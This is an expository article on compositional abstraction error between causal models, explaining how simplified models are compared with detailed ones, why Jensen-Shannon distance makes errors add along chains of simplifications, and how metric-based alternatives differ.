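# Compositional Abstraction Error between Causal Models

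## Causal models and the maps that simplify them

Compositional abstraction error measures how far a simplified causal model departs from the more detailed model it represents. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) introduced it in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, published in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Modellers usually simplify in several steps, such as merging variables and dropping arrows. Rischel and Weichwald argued that the error of the whole chain should be no greater than the sum of the errors of its steps, and they built a measure with that property. A precursor is Rischel's master's thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *The Category Theory of Causal Models*, supervised by Weichwald. Zennaro (2022) dates the thesis to 2020 in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, a review of the competing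 definitions of abstraction.

### Models, mechanisms and interventions

A causal model consists of variables joined by a graph without cycles, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. In the finite version that Rischel and Weichwald use, each variable $v$ has a finite set $\mathbf{X}_v$ of possible values and a mechanism $\varphi_v$, which gives the distribution of $v$ for every combination of values of its parents, the variables that directly cause it. The mechanism is a kernel, a rule that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. Between finite sets, a kernel is a table of probabilities with one row per input, and each row sums to 1. A variable without parents has a table with a single row.

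A toy causal model of a room consists of three probability tables, one for a heater and one for each of two air molecules. The heater $H$ is off (0) or on (1), with probability 1/2 each. Each molecule, $V_1$ and $V_2$, is slow (0) or fast (1), and its only parent is the heater. A molecule is fast with probability 0.2 when the heater is off and 0.8 when it is on.

An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$, sets a variable to a value by overriding its mechanism and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. This differs from observing the value. Observing that $V_1$ is fast raises the probability that the heater is on from 0.5 to 0.8, which in turn raises the probability that $V_2$ is fast from 0.5 to 0.68. Speeding up the first molecule by hand gives no evidence about the heater, so under $\mathrm{do}(V_1 = 1)$ both probabilities stay at 0.5.

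The interventional distribution is the joint distribution of all variables under a given intervention. If the intervention sets the variables in $S$ to the values $x_S$, then a joint state $x$ that agrees with $x_S$ has probability

$$P(x \mid \mathrm{do}(x_S)) = \prod_{v \notin S} \varphi_v\big(x_v \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(v)}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(v)$ stands for the parents of $v$, and every other state has probability zero. With $S$ empty this is the ordinary observational distribution. For a fixed $S$ the formula gives one distribution per setting $x_S$, so it is itself a kernel, from settings of $S$ to states of the whole model.

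We can also sample from the same distribution. We first fix the variables in $S$, then repeatedly pick any variable that has no value yet but whose parents all do, and draw its value from the matching row of its table, until every variable has a value. There is always a variable to pick next, because if every remaining variable had a parent without a value, we could move from parent to parent forever, which is impossible in a finite graph without cycles.

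The variables can usually be drawn in more than one order (in the toy room, either molecule can come first), but the order does not affect the joint distribution. Rischel and Weichwald prove this by swaps. If two permissible orders differ, then one of them contains two neighbouring variables that appear in the opposite order in the other. Neither variable can be a cause of the other, so each is drawn from a row that earlier draws have already settled, and swapping them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Each swap reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs by one, so the two orders coincide after finitely many swaps.

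### Exact abstraction

Earlier work asked when a simplified model agrees with the detailed one perfectly. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, worked in a slightly different format, in which each variable is a function of other variables and a noise term, so that all the randomness sits in the noise. They also gave each model a list of allowed interventions. Two maps then link the low-level (detailed) model to the high-level (simplified) one: $\tau$ turns low-level states into high-level states, and $\omega$ turns allowed low-level interventions into high-level ones. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

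$$\tau\big(P_L^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) = P_H^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}.$$

Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome (left) must give the same distribution as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simplified model (right).

Rubenstein and colleagues put two conditions on $\omega$. Every high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention. $\omega$ must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention does everything another does and perhaps more, the same must hold for their translations. They give an example in which the displayed equation holds but $\omega$ does not preserve order, and "do nothing" in the detailed model corresponds to an intervention in the simplified one.

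Averaging can be exact. Suppose $n$ causes $W_j$ act linearly on $m$ effects $Z_i$, and each cause has the same total weight $a$ on the effects taken together. If the only interventions allowed are those that set all the causes, all the effects or both, then the average effect is $an/m$ times the average cause plus averaged noise, and the two-variable model of averages is an exact transformation. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as $a/m$, which drops a factor of $n$.)

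Simplifying a causal model by replacing LDL and HDL cholesterol with their total is not exact. LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, which is why studies of total cholesterol and heart disease once contradicted one another. A diet that raises LDL and one that raises HDL can have the same effect on total cholesterol but opposite effects on heart disease, so no single mechanism from total cholesterol to heart disease can match both.

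Rubenstein and colleagues also proved that exact transformations chain, and the proof takes one line. If $\tau_1$ and $\omega_1$ lead exactly from $L$ to $M$, and $\tau_2$ and $\omega_2$ from $M$ to $H$, then

$$\tau_2\big(\tau_1(P_L^{\mathrm{do}(i)})\big) = \tau_2\big(P_M^{\mathrm{do}(\omega_1(i))}\big) = P_H^{\mathrm{do}(\omega_2(\omega_1(i)))}.$$

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that the definition is too permissive. Take two unrelated models, allow only the empty intervention, and fix the noise in each at a single value with probability one. If $\tau$ maps every state of one model to the single state the other produces, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Part of the solution is to require the equation to hold for every distribution of the noise, not just one chosen for convenience. This does not rule out a second kind of counterexample,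 which exploits the freedom to choose $\omega$. Suppose $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model and is independent of it in another. Allow only interventions on $X_1$ in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second. With $\tau$ as the identity, each model again counts as an abstraction of the other.

Beckers and Halpern let $\tau$ determine the intervention map. Given a low-level intervention, they apply $\tau$ to every low-level state compatible with it. If the resulting set is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, then that high-level intervention is the unique translation. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no translation. In the toy room, suppose the high-level state keeps the heater and replaces the molecules with a temperature $T = V_1 + V_2$, which can be 0 (cold), 1 (mild) or 2 (hot). Setting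 $(V_1, V_2)$ to either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ leaves the heater free and forces $T = 1$, so both interventions translate to $\mathrm{do}(T = 1)$. Setting only $V_1 = 1$ allows $T$ to be either 1 or 2. No high-level intervention limits $T$ to exactly those two values, so the translation is undefined.

In their terms, a $\tau$-abstraction uses this induced map and meets two further conditions. Every high-level state must be the image under $\tau$ of some low-level state. There must also be a map from low-level onto high-level noise settings under which the two models agree for each noise setting, which is stricter than agreeing in distribution. The abstraction is strong if every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart.

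Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstractions to matter most in practice. In a constructive abstraction, which is also strong, the modeller sorts the low-level variables into clusters $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, one per high-level variable, and computes each high-level value from its own cluster alone. One more cluster, $Z_{n+1}$, may hold leftover variables that the high-level model ignores. In their example, 99 voters are divided into three groups of 33, and each group's total replaces its members' individual votes.

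They conjectured that strong abstractions always take this form, up to technical conditions. Wentworth doubted this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* and later sketched a likely counterexample, in which the low-level model shuffles some of its variables by a random permutation and the high-level model has them in their proper order. Each of these high-level variables depends on the same low-level variable, the permutation, so the low-level variables can't be divided into separate clusters.

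Real cases seldom meet such conditions exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses as its running example a climate study that compressed maps of Pacific wind speeds and sea temperatures into one cause and one effect. One state of the effect matched what climatologists would usually call El Niño. The wind and temperature variables form separate clusters, yet the small model only approximated the outcomes. Two models therefore usually agree only roughly, and the link between them has to make sense before anyone has shown that they agree.

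### The three parts of a transformation

Rischel and Weichwald define a transformation $f$ from a model $M$ to a model $M'$ as a vertex map together with measurement functions and intervention kernels.

The vertex map $f_V$ sends each variable of $M$ to a variable of $M'$. It must be surjective, meaning at least one variable of $M$ maps to each variable of $M'$. In the toy room, $f_V$ sends the heater to the heater and both molecules to the temperature.

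For each high-level variable $v$, a measurement function computes its value from the values of the low-level variables assigned to it:

$$f^m_v : \prod_{f_V(u) = v} \mathbf{X}^M_u \to \mathbf{X}^{M'}_v.$$

The map is deterministic. For the temperature, it is the sum $V_1 + V_2$. In a real room, it would be some average over the motions of the air molecules, and a thermometer reading is a proxy for that average.

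The intervention kernel runs the other way. Given a value to which someone wants to set $v$, it returns a probability distribution over settings of the low-level variables assigned to $v$:

$$f^i_v : \mathbf{X}^{M'}_v \to \Delta\Big(\prod_{f_V(u) = v} \mathbf{X}^M_u\Big),$$

where $\Delta$ denotes the set of probability distributions. To carry out $\mathrm{do}(T = 2)$ in the toy room, make both molecules fast. To carry out $\mathrm{do}(T = 1)$, one molecule must be fast and the other slow, and the kernel has to settle which; a natural choice is to toss a fair coin.

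Although $\tau$ alone is enough for Beckers and Halpern, the modeller has to supply this kernel because the measurement function does not determine how an intervention comes about. Rischel and Weichwald consider a room thermometer that someone reads at noon. To set the reading from outside, one could hold a lighter next to the thermometer shortly before noon, tape the needle in place, or swap in a digital thermometer with a coarser display. These acts can produce the same reading but affect the room quite differently. The same problem arises with molecules, since a great many configurations have the same average speed.

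Rubenstein and colleagues can exclude absurd cases, such as heating a room by giving one molecule an enormous velocity, by leaving them off the list of allowed interventions. Rischel and Weichwald use a kernel, which, unlike a list, can also represent some of the remaining configurations as more likely than others. In this they follow Beckers and colleagues, who had already put probabilities on the low-level interventions. In the cholesterol case, the kernel would describe which diets people will actually prescribe, and the choice of kernel affects the size of the abstraction error.

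The vertex map assigns every low-level variable to some high-level one, so there is no counterpart to the leftover cluster of constructive abstraction. Suppose the toy room also has a variable for dust in the air, which is irrelevant at the high level. Beckers and Halpern would put it in $Z_{n+1}$. Under the 2021 definition it must join the heater or the temperature. If it joins the temperature, the temperature's measurement function need not depend on it, but setting the temperature through the intervention kernel now requires setting the dust as well. According to Zennaro, the 2020 thesis avoided this by mapping only a chosen set of relevant variables. The difference matters in neural networks, where most neurons may have no counterpart in the simple model.

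### Composing transformations

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. A category has objects and, for any two objects, a collection of maps (morphisms) from one to the other. A map from $A$ to $B$ and a map from $B$ to $C$ compose to give a map from $A$ to $C$. Composing a chain of three or more maps gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is composed first. Each object also has an identity map, which leaves any map it is composed with unchanged. Vector spaces and the linear functions between them are a standard example of a category.

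Finite sets with kernels between them form a category too. To compose a kernel $k$ from $X$ to $Y$ with a kernel $l$ from $Y$ to $Z$, sum over the intermediate values:

$$(l \circ k)(z \mid x) = \sum_{y} l(z \mid y)\, k(y \mid x).$$

Composing two kernels means multiplying their tables as matrices. An ordinary function is a kernel in which each row puts probability 1 on a single output, so measurement functions and intervention kernels belong to the same category and compose by the same rule.

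Rischel and Weichwald build a second category on top of this one, with whole causal models as objects and transformations as maps. Let $f$ be a transformation from $M$ to $M'$ and $g$ one from $M'$ to $M''$. The composite vertex map applies $f_V$ and then $g_V$. To measure $M''$ from $M$, the composite computes the values in $M'$ with $f^m$ and then applies $g^m$ to them. To translate an intervention from $M''$ to $M$, it draws a setting in $M'$ from $g^i$ and then uses $f^i$ to draw a setting in $M$ for each value in that setting. The identity transformation sends each variable to itself, leaves its value unchanged and carries out each intervention literally.

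Suppose a second step reduces the toy room's temperature $T$ to a variable $W$, with $W = 0$ for cold and $W = 1$ for mild or hot. Its intervention kernel carries out $\mathrm{do}(W = 1)$ by setting $T = 2$ with probability 3/4 and $T = 1$ with probability 1/4. In the composite, $W = 1$ whenever at least one molecule is fast. The composite intervention kernel for $\mathrm{do}(W = 1)$ makes both molecules fast with probability 3/4, only the first with probability 1/8 and only the second with probability 1/8.

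Category theory has since become a common language for this subject, but Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, still find no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. They sort the existing notions by the direction in which they map interventions. Exact transformations map concrete low-level interventions to high-level ones, while constructive abstraction, in their account, more fundamentally maps each high-level kind of intervention to a low-level one.

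Rischel and Weichwald's definition of a transformation does not require the two models to agree. One could pair the toy room with a high-level model in which the heater cools the air, or choose a kernel that carries out $\mathrm{do}(T = 1)$ by making both molecules fast, and the result would still be a transformation that composes with others. The abstraction error measures all such disagreement.

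## How the error is defined and why it adds up

Rischel and Weichwald motivate their measure with an example in which two small errors combine into a large one. Two air conditioners, with settings $A_1$ and $A_2$, affect the temperature $T$ of a room. All three variables take values from 1 to 100, and the settings are independent and uniform. In the detailed model $M$, the mechanism of $T$ has three cases:

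$$P(T = n \mid A_1, A_2) \propto \begin{cases} 1/n^2 & \text{if } A_1 = 100 \text{ and } A_2 = 100,\\ 1/n^3 & \text{if } A_1 = 100 \text{ and } A_2 \neq 100,\\ 100^{-n} & \text{if } A_1 \neq 100. \end{cases}$$

A modeller now simplifies $M$ in two steps. The model $M'$ drops the arrow from $A_2$ to $T$ but keeps the distribution of $T$ given $A_1$. Its row for $A_1 = 100$ is therefore an average over $A_2$, with weights of 1% on the first case and 99% on the second. The model $M''$ also drops the arrow from $A_1$ to $T$, so $T$ always has the distribution it has in $M$ when nobody intervenes. The variables stay the same throughout, so the measurement functions and intervention kernels leave every value unchanged.

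### The failure of KL divergence

A common measure of how far a prediction $Q$ departs from a reference distribution $P$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is the average log ratio of the two probabilities when the outcomes come from $P$. Under $\mathrm{do}(A_1 = 100, A_2 = 100)$, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the step from $M$ to $M'$ and 0.39 for the step from $M'$ to $M''$. For the whole simplification from $M$ to $M''$ it is 1.52, more than twice the sum of the steps.

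The predictions have indeed drifted far apart. The probability of a temperature above 1 is 39% in $M$, 17% in $M'$ and about 1.2% in $M''$. (Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01% for $M''$, but their definitions give $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.17 \approx 0.012$.)

The reason for the jump becomes visible if we split the divergence of the whole, writing $P$, $P'$ and $P''$ for the three models' distributions of $T$:

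$$D(P \,\|\, P'') = D(P \,\|\, P') + \sum_n P(n) \ln \frac{P'(n)}{P''(n)}.$$

The last sum is the divergence of the second step with the log ratios weighted by $P$ instead of $P'$. High temperatures are up to 100 times as probable in $M'$ as in $M''$, and more than twice as probable in $M$ as in $M'$. The sum is therefore 1.30 instead of 0.39.

The excess over the sum of the steps is small if the log ratios are small. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) bounds this excess by $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P, P')$ times the largest absolute value of $\ln(P'/P'')$. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the example, the excess is 0.91 and the bound is $2 \times 0.22 \times 4.6 \approx 2.0$.

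In general the excess has no limit. Rischel and Weichwald prove that for any small $\varepsilon$ and any large $K$, there are three distributions on a finite set for which the KL divergence is below $\varepsilon$ for both steps and above $K$ for the whole. They start from distributions on all the positive integers, proportional to $1/n^2$, $1/n^3$ and $2^{-n}$. The log ratio of either of the first two to the third grows roughly like $n$. Its sum is finite when weighted by $1/n^3$ but infinite when weighted by $1/n^2$, so the divergence is finite for both steps and infinite for the whole. Blending the first and third distributions with the middle one shrinks both steps towards zero while the whole stays infinite. Lumping together all integers beyond some large $N$ then makes the set finite.

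A modeller who uses KL divergence and compares each new model only with its predecessor may therefore end up arbitrarily far from the reference model without noticing. The only safeguard is to compare every new model directly with the reference.

### The recognition game

Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, and explain it with a game. One player chooses an intervention and tells the other, the guesser, what it is. The first player then tosses a fair coin. On heads, they carry out the intervention in the real world and measure the variables. On tails, they draw the values from the model's interventional distribution. The guesser sees the values but not the coin, and states a probability $p$ that the values came from the real world.

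The guesser scores $1 + \log_2 p$ if the values were real and $1 + \log_2(1 - p)$ if they came from the model. (Rischel and Weichwald print a minus sign in place of each plus, which would reward the guesser for giving the true source a low probability.) A guesser who always answers 1/2 scores 0, and one who is completely confident scores 1 when right and minus infinity when wrong.

The best strategy is to state the actual conditional probability. If reality has distribution $P$ and the model has distribution $Q$, this is $P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x))$ for the outcome $x$, and the expected score is

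$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac12 \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{2P(x)}{P(x) + Q(x)} + \frac12 \sum_x Q(x) \log_2 \frac{2Q(x)}{P(x) + Q(x)}.$$

This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which equals the information, in bits, that one outcome gives about the coin. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Unlike KL divergence, it is always finite, because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, and that average gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution does.

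The same game can be played with two models. Suppose the values come from either $M$ or $M''$ in the air-conditioner example, under $\mathrm{do}(A_1 = 100, A_2 = 100)$. The guesser should give $M$ a probability of 99.4% after seeing $T = 3$ and 38% after seeing $T = 1$. The expected score is 0.20 bits.

The divergence itself does not add up either. The two steps of the example have divergences of about 0.06 and 0.07 bits, which together fall short of 0.20. The square root repairs this. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced the square root as a metric, which means among other things that it satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance from $P$ to $R$ is at most the distance from $P$ to $Q$ plus the distance from $Q$ to $R$. This square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two kernels $k$ and $l$ with the same inputs and outputs, Rischel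 and Weichwald take the largest distance over all inputs:

$$d(k, l) = \max_x \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}\big(k(x), l(x)\big)}.$$

### The abstraction error

Let $f$ be a transformation from a low-level model $M$ to a high-level model $M'$, and take an intervention that sets the high-level variables in $S$ to the values $x_S$. There are two ways to predict its outcome. One is to use the interventional distribution of $M'$. The other takes a detour through $M$: draw a low-level intervention from the intervention kernels $f^i$, run $M$ under it, and apply the measurement functions $f^m$ to the result. The abstraction error is the largest Jensen-Shannon distance between the two predictions, over every choice of $S$ and $x_S$:

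$$\mathrm{error}(f) = \max_{S}\; d\Big(I^{M'}_S,\; f^m \circ I^{M}_{f_V^{-1}(S)} \circ f^i\Big).$$

Here $I^{M'}_S$ is the kernel from settings of $S$ to states of $M'$, and $f_V^{-1}(S)$ is the set of low-level variables that the vertex map sends into $S$. The distance $d$ already includes the maximum over the values $x_S$. $S$ can be empty, so the two models must also agree when nobody intervenes.

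In the toy room with a heater and two molecules, the error is 0 if the high-level model gives the temperature $T = V_1 + V_2$ the same distribution for each heater setting as the molecules do. If the high-level model instead swaps the probabilities for "on" and "off", its heater cools the air. Under $\mathrm{do}(H = 1)$, the low-level model then gives cold, mild and hot the probabilities 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, while the high-level model gives them 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The distance between these distributions is 0.68, and no other intervention gives a larger distance, so the error is 0.68. If the high-level model is correct but the intervention kernel carries out $\mathrm{do}(T = 1)$ by making both molecules fast, the high-level model predicts mild with certainty and the low-level model predicts hot with certainty, so the error is 1.

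### Why the errors add up

Suppose that $f$ leads from $M$ to $M'$ and $g$ leads from $M'$ to $M''$. The claim is that

$$\mathrm{error}(g \circ f) \le \mathrm{error}(f) + \mathrm{error}(g).$$

The first half of the proof shows, in two cases, that processing samples from both sources in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart.

Passing each outcome through the same map before the guesser sees it cannot raise the guesser's best score, because a guesser who saw the original outcome could apply the map and then guess.

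In the other case, a random draw selects the input, for instance which intervention to carry out, and both sources use the same probabilities for that draw. Telling the guesser which input came up can only help. Once the guesser knows it, the expected score is an average over the possible inputs, and an average is at most its largest term. Hence, for kernels that fit together,

$$d(h \circ k,\; h \circ l) \le d(k, l) \qquad \text{and} \qquad d(k \circ h,\; l \circ h) \le d(k, l).$$

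Now take any intervention in $M''$. There are three predictions of its outcome, one from each model, all in terms of the variables of $M''$:

$$\begin{aligned} A &= I^{M''}, \\ B &= g^m \circ I^{M'} \circ g^i, \\ C &= g^m \circ f^m \circ I^{M} \circ f^i \circ g^i. \end{aligned}$$

In a diagram of the three models stacked on top of one another, $A$ and $B$ are the two routes around the upper square. The distance between them is at most $\mathrm{error}(g)$ by definition. The predictions $B$ and $C$ differ only in the middle, where $B$ has $I^{M'}$ and $C$ has $f^m \circ I^{M} \circ f^i$. These are the two routes around the lower square, and the distance between them is at most $\mathrm{error}(f)$. Both predictions then share the kernel $g^i$ before the middle part and the function $g^m$ after it, neither of which can increase the distance. The triangle inequality joins the two squares:

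$$d(A, C) \le d(A, B) + d(B, C) \le \mathrm{error}(g) + \mathrm{error}(f).$$

Since this holds for every intervention in $M''$, it holds for the maximum, which is $\mathrm{error}(g \circ f)$.

The proof needs $\mathrm{error}(f)$ to cover all interventions in $M'$, because $g^i$ may draw any of them. It also shows that if the first step is exact, $B$ and $C$ coincide and the chain's error equals that of the second step. Méloux and colleagues use the same two-part argument for an error that averages over interventions.

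KL divergence passes the first half of the proof and fails the second. Perrone (2022), in *Markov Categories and Entropy*, shows that it satisfies

$$D(l \circ k \,\|\, l' \circ k') \le D(k \,\|\, k') + D(l \,\|\, l'),$$

so replacing both parts of a two-stage process costs at most the sum of the two replacements. This controls changes to different parts of one process. Simplifying a model repeatedly means replacing the same part several times, and for that the triangle inequality is indispensable.

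In category-theoretic terms, these results concern enriched categories, where the maps from one object to another have more structure than a plain set and composition must respect that structure. For kernels between finite sets, the structure is a distance between any two kernels with the same input and output sets, and composing both with a third kernel never increases it. Causal models have a simpler enrichment, in which each transformation has an error and the error of a composite is at most the sum of the errors of its parts. The proof of additivity uses only the triangle inequality and the two processing inequalities, so it works for any other distance between kernels that satisfies them. Some distances, such as Wasserstein distance, satisfy these inequalities only if the modeller restricts the maps.

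For the air conditioners, the largest distance occurs under $\mathrm{do}(A_1 = 100, A_2 = 100)$ in both steps and in the whole, so the distances under that intervention are the abstraction errors:

| Measure | $M$ to $M'$ | $M'$ to $M''$ | Sum of steps | $M$ to $M''$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, natural logarithms | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
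| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Rischel and Weichwald report the values in the middle row, although the maximum of 1 in their definition requires base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the largest possible distance is $\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.83$. Changing the base rescales every error by the same factor and does not affect additivity.

### Error against reality

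Everything so far compares one model with another. A low error relative to $M$ is of little use if $M$ is wrong, and $M'$ may be closer to reality than $M$. Rischel and Weichwald therefore consider implemented models, which are causal models together with a procedure for measuring their variables and a physical way of carrying out each intervention. Let $e(M)$ be the best expected score in the recognition game between reality and $M$, under the intervention that makes them easiest to tell apart. This score is a divergence, so its square root is a distance.

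Suppose that experimenters have estimated $e(M)$ and that $f$ leads from $M$ to a simpler model $M'$. The implementations have to match in two ways. Carrying out an intervention of $M'$ must have the same effect as drawing an intervention of $M$ from $f^i$ and carrying that out. Measuring a variable of $M'$ must amount to measuring the corresponding variables of $M$ and applying $f^m$. Reality then takes the place of the lowest model in the proof of additivity. The distance between reality and $M$ is at most $\sqrt{e(M)}$, translating both into the terms of $M'$ cannot increase it, and the step from $M$ to $M'$ adds at most $\mathrm{error}(f)$:

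$$\sqrt{e(M')} \le \sqrt{e(M)} + \mathrm{error}(f).$$

If $e(M)$ is 0.01 bits and $\mathrm{error}(f)$ is 0.1, then $\sqrt{e(M')}$ is at most 0.2, and $e(M')$ is at most 0.04 bits. This bound requires no new experiments. The triangle inequality also gives a lower bound, $\sqrt{e(M')} \ge \mathrm{error}(f) - \sqrt{e(M)}$, so the simpler model must be inaccurate if its error relative to an accurate reference model is large.

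The inequality is guaranteed only when the matching conditions hold, and Rischel and Weichwald state these conditions informally. They do not define "has the same effect" or "the same" mathematically, and they assume that an experimenter can make the random draw from $f^i$ without disturbing the experiment. They also expect, but do not prove, that each transformation determines a unique matching implementation of $M'$. The bound uses the worst case over all interventions in $M$, but in practice experimenters can usually try only some of them.

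### Limits of the bound

Additivity gives an upper bound on the total error, but the bound becomes useless for long chains. Ten steps with an error of 0.1 each have a bound of 1, which is the largest possible distance between two distributions with base-2 logarithms. To learn anything about the final model, the modeller would have to compare it directly with the first one.

The bound can also be far too high, because later errors may cancel earlier ones. If we simplify the toy room to the model in which the heater cools the air, and then replace that model with the correct one, each step has an error of 0.68. The bound is therefore 1.36, but the composite error is 0. In the air-conditioner example, both steps shift the prediction for $T$ in the same direction, and the bound of 0.50 is close to the true error of 0.45.

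Although errors add along a chain of models, checking a single model piece by piece can miss errors. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) proves that a high-level model can predict the effect of $X$ on $Y$ and that of $Y$ on $Z$ without error and still get the effect of $X$ on $Z$ wrong. For example, let $X$ and $Y$ be independent fair coins, and let $Z$ copy $X$. A simplified model with three independent fair coins correctly predicts that setting $X$ does not affect $Y$ and that setting $Y$ does not affect $Z$, but it misses that $X$ determines $Z$. The abstraction error detects this, with a value of 0.56, because it compares the joint distribution of all the variables under every intervention.

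Checking every intervention takes a lot of computation. A high-level model with $n$ variables has $2^n$ sets of variables to intervene on, which is more than a million sets for 20 variables. The variables in each set can also take many values. The air-conditioner model has only three variables and eight sets, but each variable can be left alone or set to one of 100 values, which makes $101^3 = 1{,}030{,}301$ interventions. Only one of these produces the error of 0.24 in the first step, so a search that skipped it would report a smaller error.

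## How the choice of distance and of interventions changes the error

The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores how far apart the values of a variable are. If a detailed model of a room predicts a temperature of 20.00 degrees and a simplified one predicts 20.01, the distance between the predictions is 1, the same as if the simplified model had predicted 90. Two years before Rischel and Weichwald, Beckers and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the difference between values into account.

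### A metric on the high-level states

In their approach, the modeller first chooses a metric $d_H$ on the states of the high-level model, which expresses how bad it is to mistake one state for another. With numerical variables it could be a weighted distance,

$$d_H(x, x') = \sqrt{w_1 (x_1 - x_1')^2 + \dots + w_n (x_n - x_n')^2}.$$

A researcher who cares about people's height but not their gender can give height a weight of 1 and gender a weight of 0. (Strictly, a metric allows a distance of 0 only between identical states, so the second weight should be tiny instead.)

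Beckers and colleagues put all randomness into noise variables. A setting $u$ of the noise variables describes the background conditions, and together with an intervention $i$ it determines a single state, $L(u, i)$ in the low-level model and $H(u, i)$ in the high-level model. As in exact abstraction, $\tau$ translates states and $\omega$ translates interventions. A further map $\tau_U$ matches background conditions in $L$ with background conditions in $H$. The distance between the models is

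$$d_\tau(L, H) = \min_{\tau_U} \max_{i,\, u}\; d_H\Big(\tau\big(L(u, i)\big),\; H\big(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\big)\Big).$$

The distance takes the maximum error over interventions and background conditions, but the minimum over matches, because Beckers and colleagues consider the choice of match unimportant. If the distance is at most $\alpha$, then $H$ is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction of $L$, and when $\alpha = 0$ the abstraction is exact.

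When the noise has a probability distribution, one variant of the error averages over all background conditions instead of taking the worst ones, but still takes the worst case over interventions. Another variant, for modellers who worry only about serious mistakes, uses the probability that the distance reaches some threshold.

Rischel and Weichwald describe this measure as a version of their own that uses a Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen-Shannon distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Their description is not quite right, because the same match of background conditions has to be used for all interventions.

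Suppose that in two models, half of all patients recover without a drug. The drug has no effect in the first model and reverses every patient's outcome in the second. The recovery rate is 1/2 with and without the drug in both models, so the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances are both 0. But however we match the patients between the models, each matched pair has different outcomes under exactly one of the two interventions. If we count each mismatch as an error of 1, the average error is at least 1/2 under one of the interventions. The measure of Beckers and colleagues therefore also captures differences in what would have happened to the same patient, which the abstraction error does not.

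### For and against choosing a metric

Rischel and Weichwald grant that a metric lets the modeller focus on what matters, but they object that a metric on high-level states presupposes the high-level variables, so anyone comparing candidate abstractions has to judge the importance of variables they have just introduced. Choosing a metric also takes detailed knowledge of the system and of the model's purpose, and someone with that knowledge could instead test the model directly by the actions it leads to. If the purpose is unknown, Rischel and Weichwald argue, the error should measure how closely the model resembles the reference model, so that the model is useful for many tasks.

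A small Jensen-Shannon distance limits the error in expected payoffs when payoffs are bounded. If two distributions are at distance $d$ (in base 2), Pinsker's inequality implies that their total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln 2}\, d \approx 1.18\, d$. For any action whose payoff lies between 0 and 1, the expected payoffs under the two distributions differ by no more than that. With an error of 0.1, the simplified model's expected payoff is therefore off by at most 0.12 for any task with payoffs in this range.

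However, a large distance doesn't show that a model is useless, as the prediction of 20.01 degrees illustrates. Modellers also often know something about which mistakes matter, even if they don't know every decision that will depend on the model. For example, a weather forecaster can be sure that a ten-degree error is worse than a one-degree error.

The Jensen-Shannon distance still requires the modeller to judge which differences matter. If both models round temperatures to whole degrees, 20.00 and 20.01 become the same value and the distance drops from 1 to 0. The modeller then makes that judgement by choosing which values a variable can take, instead of by choosing a metric.

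Because a metric must be symmetric, a modeller cannot use one to penalise a missed disease more than a false alarm. Rischel and Weichwald point out that additivity does not depend on symmetry, so a modeller could use an asymmetric measure of error that meets the other conditions in the proof.

### Why the order of simplification matters

When each level has its own metric, errors no longer simply add up. Beckers and colleagues study chains that combine an exact abstraction with an approximation, which is a model with the same variables but different mechanisms.

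Suppose $H$ is an exact abstraction of $L$, and the modeller then replaces $H$ with a model $H'$ whose predictions are always within $\alpha$ of those of $H$. The translated state of $L$ equals the state of $H$, so it is within $\alpha$ of the state of $H'$. Therefore $H'$ is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction of $L$.

Now suppose the approximation comes first. The modeller replaces $L$ with a model $L'$ whose predictions are always within $\alpha$ of those of $L$, and $H$ is an exact abstraction of $L'$. The bound of $\alpha$ uses the low-level metric $d_L$, but the error of $H$ uses the high-level metric $d_H$, and $\tau$ may move states further apart. The error is at most $k\alpha$, where

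$$k = \max_{i,\, u} \frac{d_H\big(\tau(L(u, i)),\, \tau(L'(u, i))\big)}{d_L\big(L(u, i),\, L'(u, i)\big)}$$

is the largest factor by which $\tau$ stretches the distance between the two models' predictions, wherever they differ.

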